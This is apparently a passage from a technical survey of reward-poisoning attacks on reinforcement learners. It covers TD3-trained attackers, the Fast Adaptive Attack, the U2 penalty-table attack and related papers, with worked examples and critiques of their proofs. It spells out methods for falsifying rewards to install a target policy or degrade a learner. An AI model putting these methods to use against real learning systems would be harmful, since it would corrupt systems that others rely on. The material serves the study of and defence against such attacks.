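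Because the margin η is positive, a tie still adds to the loss. A state adds nothing once an acceptable action leads by at least η. For example, suppose the learner on the chain holds the true values and η = 0.01. An unacceptable action leads only in state 1, by 0.1385, so the loss is 0.1385 + 0.01 = 0.1485. If the attacker lowers the Q-value of moving right in state 1 by 0.05, the loss falls to 0.0985, while the yes-or-no penalty stays at 1.

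A drawback of the hinge loss on the chain is that, unlike J, it gives the attacker an extra penalty for making states 2, 3 and 4 wrong on the way to the wall. In the 26-step run with η = 0.01, the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.215 after six steps, then falls to zero.

TD3 also discounts later losses by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a learner that stays wrong forever adds only as much loss as 100 undiscounted steps would. The discounted loss is about 1.6 for the run above, and about 3.0 if the attacker lets the same learner walk into the goal forever. J is 26 for the first attack and infinite for the second, but the loss that TD3 minimises is only about twice as large for the second.

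### What training achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained each attacker for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, evaluated it every ten episodes, and kept the version that performed best. They tried TD3 alone and in combination with the hand-built Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA). In the combination, FAA chooses δ and TD3 learns a correction δ′, so the learner receives r + δ + δ′. They don't say whether Δ limits the sum or each part separately. If it limits each part, the combined attack at Δ = 1 could change a reward by up to 2, which would give it an unfair advantage in the comparison.

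Zhang and colleagues compared the attackers on a 6-state chain, a 12-state chain and a 10 by 10 grid with two target policies, using 20 test runs each. TD3 alone never got the learner to prefer the target action in every target state, and succeeded only in states that the learner often visits anyway. The researchers suspect that TD3 explored poorly, since adding random noise to δ seldom produces the long series of consistent pushes that would lead a learner to a remote state. The discounting and the hinge loss may have contributed by giving the attacker only a small penalty when the learner prefers the wrong action in remote states.

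Starting from the hand-built attack, TD3 found better attacks. The chain shows where the hand-built attack could be improved. On step 4 of the 26-step run, the learner leaves state 4 by going left, and the attacker adds 0.1 to the reward to keep left as the highest-valued action there. The learner doesn't need to go left from state 4 again, so an attacker who looked ahead would add nothing. The true reward would then put left's value below right's, which would complete the attack on state 4.

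The attacker can finish state 3 in the same way on step 7, and state 2 on step 8 by subtracting 0.083. On step 9 the learner tries right in state 1, and the true reward of −0.1 is enough to put right below the untried left. All four states are correct after nine steps instead of 26, and the learner never hits the wall. No attack on this learner can be faster, because it goes right on its first visit to each of states 4, 3 and 2 and has to come back each time. The simulated learner explores, so its minimum may be different, but its average of 13 suggests that little improvement is possible on the five-state chain.

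### Two targets on the same grid

On the grid, as on the chain, each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. In both target policies, the target states form a path, with the target action in each state leading to the next. An attacker who gets the learner to the start of the path can teach the target actions in order, since taking each one moves the learner to the state where the next is taught.

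The Fast Adaptive Attack begins with the target state farthest from the start, which is the top-left square for both targets. In the first target, this square is the beginning of the path, so the hand-built attack is already fast and TD3 could hardly improve it. The second target has more states, and the top-left square is in the middle of its path. The learner can follow the path from there to the end, but the attacker then has to bring it back to the earlier states. The hand-built attack took about 1,000 steps to teach the whole second target, and the combined attack took about 500.

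Training therefore helps more when the farthest-first rule suits the target poorly. Two targets on one grid are too few to show how often that happens.

### What J leaves out

J counts only the steps of the live attack. Training the attacker took another 5,000 × 1,000 = 5 million simulated steps, and on the five-state chain the trained attacker needed about 17 fewer live steps than the hand-built attack. Zhang and colleagues also chose TD3's settings by a grid search on the 6-state chain, which is one of their four tests. The total number of training steps was therefore higher, and the result on that chain may somewhat overstate how well the attack works.

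Simulated steps may be a small burden for an attacker who gets only one chance at a valuable target, but they require an accurate simulator of both the environment and the learner. The attacker must know the environment's transition probabilities and true rewards, and the learner's α, γ, ε and starting table. Without a simulator, it would need thousands of fresh learners to practise on. Zhang and colleagues don't test a trained attacker on a learner whose settings differ from those in training, so their results don't show how much simulator errors would matter.

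### A deep Q-network on CartPole

The same formulation applies to learners without a Q-table if the attacker can observe everything that determines how they act and update. For example, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network and learns from stored past steps, so its internal state consists of the network's parameters and those steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a standard task in which the learner moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each step gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 200 steps have passed. They first trained a DQN until it kept the pole up for all 200 steps. Then they froze every layer except the last, to keep the attacker's state small, and let the DQN keep learning under attack. The attacker aimed to make the DQN perform as badly as possible, and the attacker's loss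 on each step was the expected total reward of the DQN's current policy.

They compared the TD3 attacker with one that always subtracted 1.1. The constant attack turns each reward of 1 into −0.1, so keeping the pole up for 200 steps gives a total of −20, while dropping it after ten gives only −1. A learner that maximises these rewards will drop the pole, but the DQN got worse much faster under the TD3 attack.

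The CartPole result is little evidence that the attacker could install a target policy. The attacker only had to make the DQN fail, which can happen in many ways, while a target policy requires specific actions in every target state at once. That is harder in a network, because one update changes the estimates for many states instead of a single table entry. The comparison with a constant −1.1 doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptivity either, since that is only one fixed attack and probably not the best.

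### Later work on computing the best attack

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan, Wu and colleagues also treat the attack as a higher-level decision process, which they call a meta-MDP. Their attacker can alter states, observations, actions and rewards. They prove that the best policy in the meta-MDP is the best attack, and that the attacker can compute it in polynomial time if the environment has finitely many possible rewards.

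The theorem assumes that the victim follows a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a victim that is still learning. If the policy depends only on the current observation, an attacker who controls only rewards can't change what the victim does. The best way for that attacker to minimise the rewards received is to deliver the lowest one allowed on every step. McMahan and colleagues attack observations, states and actions in an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with lava, which lowers the victim's total reward from 3 to −100, 0 and −160 respectively. They don't show a reward attack in that experiment.

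The result extends to victims with a finite memory, where the computing time is polynomial in the size of the policy written out as a list with an entry for every possible memory. A Q-table could count as such a memory if the learner rounded its entries. But with 1,000 levels for each of the eight entries on the chain, the list would cover 10²⁴ tables, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to compute the best attack on a Q-learner.

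Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, study repeated games against a victim that is still learning. The strategic player knows the victim's Q-learning rule and can track the victim's Q-values, which are the state of the strategic player's decision process. The strategic player can't falsify rewards and influences them only through its own moves.

They prove that a small change in the opponent's Q-values changes the best payoff the strategic player can get by only a limited amount. The strategic player can therefore round the Q-values to a finite grid and solve the smaller problem, and they bound the payoff lost by rounding. In the prisoner's dilemma, this method raised the strategic player's average payoff to 0.205, from 0.104 when it used Q-learning itself.

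The bound is very loose at the settings of that experiment. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the player rounds each of the two Q-values to the middle of one of 100 intervals, the bound allows a loss of about 177, while the largest possible discounted payoff is 5. The proof also assumes that the opponent uses a softmax rule, so its action probabilities change smoothly with its Q-values. Under the ε-greedy rule, an arbitrarily small change in Q-values can reverse the learner's preference, so the proof doesn't cover the learner that Zhang and colleagues attack. The games also have no changing states, so the strategic player never has to steer its opponent from one state to another.

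Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a convex quadratic program to decide whether an environment is attackable by their definition, which concerns the total change to the rewards. The program finds the fixed false rewards that give the target actions the widest lead while leaving the target actions' own rewards unchanged. The environment is attackable exactly when this lead is positive. The program doesn't optimize the speed of the attack, and it covers only the states that the target policy visits. On the chain, it would leave out state 1, the only state where the attacker wants something unusual.

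Other researchers have also trained attackers without proving them optimal. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) trained attackers to lower the learner's true reward, with no target policy, by falsifying 40% of its rewards. One kind of attacker added a fixed amount to each action's reward. The other was adaptive and based its changes on past actions and true rewards, without access to the learner's estimates. In a task with one state and five actions, the researchers measured how much less reward the learner earned over 500 steps than it would have by always choosing the best action.

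Against Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, the shortfall rose from 9 without an attack to 94 under the fixed attack and 104 under the adaptive one. The uncertainty on the last figure is about 27, which is too large to show which attack was stronger. The difference was much larger against a neural network that Sasnauskas and colleagues had trained to resist fixed attacks. Its shortfall was 23 under the fixed attack trained against it and 88 under the adaptive one.

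They also attacked Q-learning on a 5 by 5 grid, using only the fixed kind of attack. The learner's average reward per episode was 224.7 under the attack trained against it and 225.6 without an attack. But they trained this attacker for only 5 rounds, compared with 300 for those they trained against neural networks, so the result is weak evidence that Q-learning can withstand such attacks.

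## Attacking unknown learners in an unknown environment

An attacker who trains a second agent needs an accurate simulator of both the environment and the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues designed the U2 attack for an attacker who can simulate neither. In their setting, N learners, which may use different algorithms, train one after another in the same environment for T steps each. Their examples are vehicle autopilots and personal assistants that adapt to their users separately. At each step, the attacker sees the state, action and true reward, and can replace the reward.

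The attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment, giving them random rewards and observing what they do. It then chooses a fixed table of penalties and applies it to all the remaining learners. It tries to minimize the average, over all N · T steps, of the size of each reward change plus a constant λ for each off-target action. Individual reward changes can be any size.

### What stands in for knowledge of the algorithm

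The attacker assumes that, with high probability, the number of clearly suboptimal actions any learner takes grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. An action is clearly suboptimal in a state if no policy with a return within κ of the best would take it there. The attacker also assumes that, after T steps, the learner finds a policy within τ of the best with probability at least 1 − β. The attacker doesn't have to know τ, β or how the number of clearly suboptimal actions grows.

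Under these assumptions, the attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, because such a learner ends up doing whatever the rewards make clearly best. If the false rewards put the target policy more than κ ahead of every other policy, every off-target action is clearly suboptimal, so the learner takes few of them, whether it keeps a Q-table, builds a model of the environment or does something else.

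According to Rakhsha and colleagues, any no-regret learner qualifies, and the learners they list include the optimistic Q-learner that Jin and colleagues study. The reason is easy to see for the count of suboptimal actions if the learner keeps to one policy during each episode. When that policy includes a clearly suboptimal action, the learner's expected return for the episode falls more than κ short of the optimum. A learner whose total shortfall is 1,000 can therefore have at most 1,000/κ such episodes on average.

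### The penalty table in a known environment

U2 builds on what Rakhsha and colleagues call a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the environment but not the learning algorithm. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) developed this attack for learners that maximise their average reward. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), also covers discounted rewards.

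The attacker doesn't change the rewards for target actions and subtracts a fixed penalty b(s, a) from the reward for every other action. Let V†(s) be the true value of following the target policy from state s, and Q†(s, a) the true value of taking action a in s and then following the target policy.

1. The target actions keep their true rewards, so V† stays the same.
2. The penalty lowers Q†(s, a) by exactly b(s, a), because the learner pays it once and then returns to the target policy.
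3. Compare the target policy with a neighbour, a policy that takes a in s and agrees with the target everywhere else. Let μ(s) be the share of its discounted time that the neighbour spends in s. Measured as average reward per step, which is the discounted sum times 1 − γ, the neighbour's return is lower than the target's by μ(s) · (V†(s) − Q†(s, a) + b(s, a)).
4. Require this difference to be at least κ and solve for b.

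The smallest penalty that works is

b(s, a) = max(0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + κ/μ(s))

The target policy only has to beat its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. If the target is the best policy, any policy that differs from it in several states can be improved by restoring the target action in one of them. Repeating this leads to a neighbour at least as good as the original policy. The attacker therefore has to check |S| · (|A| − 1) policies instead of |A| to the power |S|. The penalties also don't affect each other, so every entry in this table is as small as possible at the same time.

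For example, suppose a learner moves between two states, A and B, and can stay or leave in each. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The run starts in A or B with equal probability and never ends, and γ = 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to leave B and stay in A, and sets κ = 0.1.

The target policy receives no reward, so V† is 0 in both states. Staying in B once is worth 1, and the neighbour that stays in B spends half its discounted time there, so the penalty for staying in B is 1 − 0 + 0.1/0.5 = 1.2. Leaving A once is worth 0, and the neighbour that leaves A spends half its discounted time in A, so the penalty for leaving A is 0 − 0 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

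| In A | In B | True return per step | Return per step after the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | leave (target) | 0 | 0 |
| stay | stay | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| leave | leave | 0 | −0.1 |
| leave | stay | 0.95 | −0.2 |

Staying in B forever has a true discounted value of 10, but a penalty of 1.2 is enough because it applies on every step the learner stays.

### A missing factor of 1 − γ

The formula is correct if return means average reward per step, which is how the 2020 papers define it. The U2 paper instead defines return as the plain discounted sum, which is 1/(1 − γ) times larger, but keeps the formula and the lemma behind it. With that definition, the last term should be κ(1 − γ)/μ(s).

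In the example, if the attacker wants the target's discounted sum to be 0.1 ahead, penalties of 1.02 and 0.02 are enough. The published formula gives 1.2 and 0.2, which put the target ahead by 1. The attack still works, but the penalties are larger than necessary, so the claim that no smaller table would work is false under the paper's own definition.

The proof for the exploration phase has the same mismatch, again in the conservative direction. All the results still hold if κ and τ are measured per step, as they are in the numbers below.

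### Exploring with coin flips

In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin flip, 1 or 0. It doesn't yet know the environment, so it can't design rewards that lead the learner anywhere in particular. With coin flips, all actions are equally good, and a competent learner can find that out only by trying them.

The proof compares the coin-flip environment with two alternatives that differ from it only in one action a in one state s. The coin for that action lands on 1 with probability ½ + τ/g in the first alternative and ½ − τ/g in the second, where g is the smallest share of time that any policy taking a in s spends in s. This bias is just large enough that every policy within τ of the best takes a in s in the first alternative, and none does in the second.

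Suppose the learner seldom tries a in s when all coins are fair. The few flips it sees would be nearly as likely with a slightly biased coin, so it would behave much the same way in either alternative. In one of them, its final choice in s is therefore wrong with probability above β. This contradicts the assumption that the learner nearly always finds a policy within τ of the best. The argument requires the learner's guarantee to hold even in environments it never encounters.

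In the two-state example, suppose τ = 0.01 and β = 0.001. Any policy that stays in B spends at least half its time there, so g = 0.5 and the biased coins land on 1 with probability 0.52 or 0.48. A test with a fixed number of flips needs about 6,000 to tell them apart with an error rate of 0.1%. For leaving B, g is 0.05, so the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and about 60 flips are enough.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lemma that guarantees much less. With probability at least 0.9, the learner stays in B at least 60 times, but the lower bound for leaving B is below one visit. The bound grows as (g/τ)², so a learner that gets ten times closer to the best policy is guaranteed to give the attacker a hundred times as many observations.

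Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the lemma is also useful outside attacks, when researchers want a learner to collect data about an environment before anyone has chosen a task. The lemma shows that any no-regret algorithm will do this if it receives coin flips as rewards.

### From observations to penalties

While the learners explore, the attacker counts how often each action has led to each next state and averages the true rewards, which it still sees. It then puts a confidence interval around each estimate. After n observations of an action, the interval for its reward has a half-width of u/√n, and the interval for its transition probabilities allows a total error of up to w/√n. The constants u and w grow with the square root of log N so that all the intervals hold throughout the exploration phase with probability at least 1 − p, where the attacker chooses the failure probability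 p.

An environment is plausible if it fits inside all the intervals. The attacker needs a table that works in every plausible environment, so it replaces each part of the formula with its worst case:

worst-case b(s, a) = max(0, highest plausible Q†(s, a) − lowest plausible V†(s) + κ / lowest plausible μ(s))

The attacker finds these values by robust policy evaluation. To get the lowest value of a policy, it starts with every state's value at zero and repeatedly recalculates them, each time using the lowest plausible reward and the plausible transition probabilities that favour the worst next states. To get the highest value, it uses the highest plausible reward and the plausible transition probabilities that favour the best next states. To get the lowest μ(s), it runs the lowest-value calculation with a reward of 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere.

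Suppose the attacker in the two-state example knows the transitions exactly and each reward to within 0.01. The lowest plausible value of the target policy from B is −0.1, and the highest plausible value of staying in B once is 1.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.10. The penalty rises from 1.2 to 1.10 + 0.10 + 0.2 = 1.4.

Most of this increase is avoidable. The highest Q† and the lowest V† come from different environments, and the real environment can't be both. A penalty of 1.22 is enough in every plausible environment. U2 is less precise, but its calculation takes only about |S| · |A| runs of policy evaluation.

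The attacker also has to decide when to stop exploring. Stopping early leaves wide intervals and large penalties, while continuing wastes learners. Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker choose a tolerance m, and it stops once it can be sure that no penalty exceeds its ideal value by more than m. It can check this without knowing the ideal values, because the widths of the intervals limit the excess. With n now the number of observations of the least-tried action, the main part of that limit is

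(4u + 4γ · (range of rewards) · w) / ((1 − γ)² · √n)

The attacker needs many observations because of the factor (1 − γ)². In the two-state example with N = 10,000, p = 0.05, m = 0.5 and a noise scale of 1, it needs about 70 million observations of each action. If the learners spread their steps evenly and each trains for a million steps, the attacker needs about 280 learners. At γ = 0.99, it would need about 10,000 times as many observations.

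### The cost theorem

Rakhsha and colleagues bound the average cost per step. With probability at least 1 − 4p, it is at most

(k₀/N) · (largest |R| + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ) + (largest b + λ + m) · (suboptimal steps per learner)/T

Here R is the expected reward, σ is the noise scale, b is the ideal penalty table and k₀ is a bound on the number of learners the exploration phase uses up.

The k₀/N term comes from exploration. On each exploration step, the attacker may have to replace the whole reward and also incur the penalty for an off-target action. The σ term covers the noise in the true rewards, which the coin flips also remove. It is large because the proof bounds every noise value by the largest likely one. The share of learners used for exploration shrinks as N grows, since k₀ grows only as log N. This logarithm comes from the confidence intervals, which have to be slightly wider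 when there are more learners.

The rest of the bound is the cost of attacking the remaining learners. Only their few suboptimal steps add to this cost, because the attack cost is zero when they follow the target policy. This part shrinks as T grows, because those steps become a smaller share of the total, but it doesn't shrink as N grows. An attacker with complete knowledge of the environment would have the same bound without m or the exploration phase. U2 therefore comes close to that attacker's bound only when there are many learners and each trains for a long time.

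The theorem holds only if τ is below μ_min/(2√2) and β is below 1/(8 · |S| · |A|), where μ_min is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state example, μ_min is 0.05, because a learner that leaves B and stays in A is in B only at the start of a run. The values τ = 0.01 and β = 0.001 meet both conditions.

For those values and a trillion learners, k₀ is about 33 billion in an environment with two states and two actions, while the estimate from the stopping rule was 280. The gap arises mostly because the theorem relies on the guaranteed number of visits, which is tiny, and uses μ_min for every state. In this example, the theorem shows that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the learners but gives no useful estimate of how many learners it needs.

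Rakhsha and colleagues report no experiments with U2, so the evidence for it is the proof and simulations of the attack it builds on. Their paper is a preprint, and Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) still cited it as one in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) does test its attack on deep learners, but only on those that adjust a policy directly.

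### Learners that never stop exploring

A Q-learner with a constant exploration rate is not a no-regret learner. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes an off-target action on 5% of steps however long it trains, so the number of suboptimal steps grows in proportion to T.

The penalties can still teach this learner the target policy, since they form a fixed reward function and the learner's Q-table converges. But the cost per step no longer falls to zero. In the two-state example with λ = 1, the learner would stay in A about 95% of the time, and the attacker's cost would remain about 0.06 per step.

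Rakhsha and colleagues saw this effect in their 2020 simulations, in which the attacker knew the environment and could also falsify transitions. They used a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task, and averaged results over 20 runs. The learners were UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that keeps optimistic estimates of its environment, and a Q-learner with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. The share of off-target actions and the average cost kept falling for UCRL but levelled off for the Q-learner. The total cost of another attack, which changed the rewards and transitions of target actions, grew in proportion to the length of the run.

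Coin flips also work badly on an ε-greedy learner with an all-zero table. The rewards average ½, so the first action the learner tries usually ends up with a positive estimate while the others stay at zero. The learner then repeats that action and tries the others only when it explores at random. The attacker could still collect its observations this way, but the lemma doesn't give the number of learners it would need.

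U2 is hard to compare with the Fast Adaptive Attack because Zhang and colleagues prove their bound for a learner with constant ε, which the U2 theorem excludes. Neither theorem shows how much an attacker loses by not knowing the learner and its environment.

### The test on the chain

Rakhsha and colleagues also assume that every policy visits every state, so μ_min is above zero. The five-state chain violates this assumption, because a learner that moves right from the start state never visits states 1, 2 and 3.

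The target policy therefore earns the same return as the policy that goes right everywhere. No penalty can make their returns differ, and the formula divides by μ(1) = 0. U2 would never leave its exploration phase, because its stopping rule could never be met.

Starting each episode in a random state from 1 to 4 solves this problem. With κ = 0.01, the formula then changes only the reward for going right in state 1, because the target policy already beats its other neighbours by the required margin. Going right once from state 1 has a value of 0.385 and staying at the wall has a value of −1, a difference of 1.385. The neighbour that goes right in state 1 spends 0.025 of its discounted time there, which adds 0.01/0.025 = 0.4. The attacker therefore subtracts 1.785 from the reward.

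Even without the margin, 1.385 is about 13 times the 0.103 change that is enough when a fixed attack may alter every reward. The smaller attack raises the reward for staying at the wall. U2 never changes the reward for a target action, so it can only lower the reward for leaving the wall.

Random starts also remove the long wait to reach the wall that made fixed attacks slow.

Episodes can start less often in states 1, 2 and 3, but this weakens the guarantee. If each of these states starts only 1% of episodes, μ_min falls from 0.025 to 0.001. The penalty in state 1 rises to about 11.4, because the same margin in overall return must come from a state the learner seldom visits. The number of observations the theorem requires grows roughly as 1/μ_min⁴, so it increases several hundred thousand times.

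Random slips would also satisfy the condition. If every move went left by accident 5% of the time, the learner would eventually reach the wall under any policy. But μ_min would shrink exponentially as the chain got longer, so the theorem would require exponentially many observations and an exponentially small τ. The theorem therefore either excludes the environments where a fixed attack has to wait longest or includes the wait in its bound. This problem didn't arise in the 2020 simulations because each move sent the learner to a random state with probability 0.1.

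The exploration proof also has a gap. It assumes that every policy is equally good under coin-flip rewards, which is true only if the learner's choices don't affect episode length. On the chain, entering the goal from state 4 ends the episode after one more flip, for an expected return of ½, while wandering forever has an expected return of ½ / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A competent learner soon stops entering the goal, so the attacker gets few observations of that action.

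The mistake doesn't make the attack unsafe, because the stopping rule uses the actual visits so far. But k₀ no longer limits the number of learners. Flipping between +½ and −½ would fix this, because every policy would then be worth zero however long its episodes lasted.

### What the attacker still has to know and control

U2's attacker still needs to know the states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise scale of the rewards. It could estimate the starting distribution from observation, but it can't observe the discount factor, which is part of the learners' objective.

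The attack can fail if the attacker guesses the learners' discount factor γ wrong. On the chain with random starts, an attacker who assumes γ = 0.9 subtracts 1.785 from the reward for going right in state 1. If the learners use γ = 0.99, staying at the wall has value −10 and going right has value about 0.58, so they keep going right unless the penalty is above about 10.6.

The attacker must also be able to overwrite every reward during exploration. Rakhsha and colleagues' own example doesn't meet this requirement, because a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews can add to the real ones but can't replace them all with random signals. Anyone who watched the rewards would also easily notice the exploration phase, because the rewards wouldn't depend on the learner's actions.

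An attacker can skip exploration if it already has enough observations, for example from watching other learners train normally. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a cost bound for this case too, in which the penalties exceed their ideal values by an amount that depends on the least-observed action. This makes natural data difficult to use, because the attacker needs to know about bad actions to set its penalties, and learners that are doing well seldom take them.

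### Adapting between learners

U2 is non-adaptive within each learner's training, because neither the coin flips nor the penalty table depends on what the learner has learned so far. The attacker changes its behaviour only between learners, when it checks the stopping rule.

The attacker does not need to know the learner's Q-table or algorithm, because a fixed table of false rewards gives each learner an ordinary environment, where the learner's own guarantee applies. Zhang and colleagues have to prove that their adaptive attack works on a particular learning rule, whereas U2 relies on the guarantee already proved for each learner.

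In return, the attacker gives up control over where the learner goes. It can't make left look good on the way to the wall and then reverse this once the learner arrives. It also can't reduce the penalty for a learner that needs less, or respond when one is learning slowly. The speed of the attack depends on how well the learners explore on their own.

Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that the attacker could adapt more gradually between learners, instead of switching once from exploration to attack. They propose that it treat each learner as a trial of one reward table and choose which table to try next. The attacker could then start to impose the target policy while still gathering information, but they leave the design of such an attack to future work.
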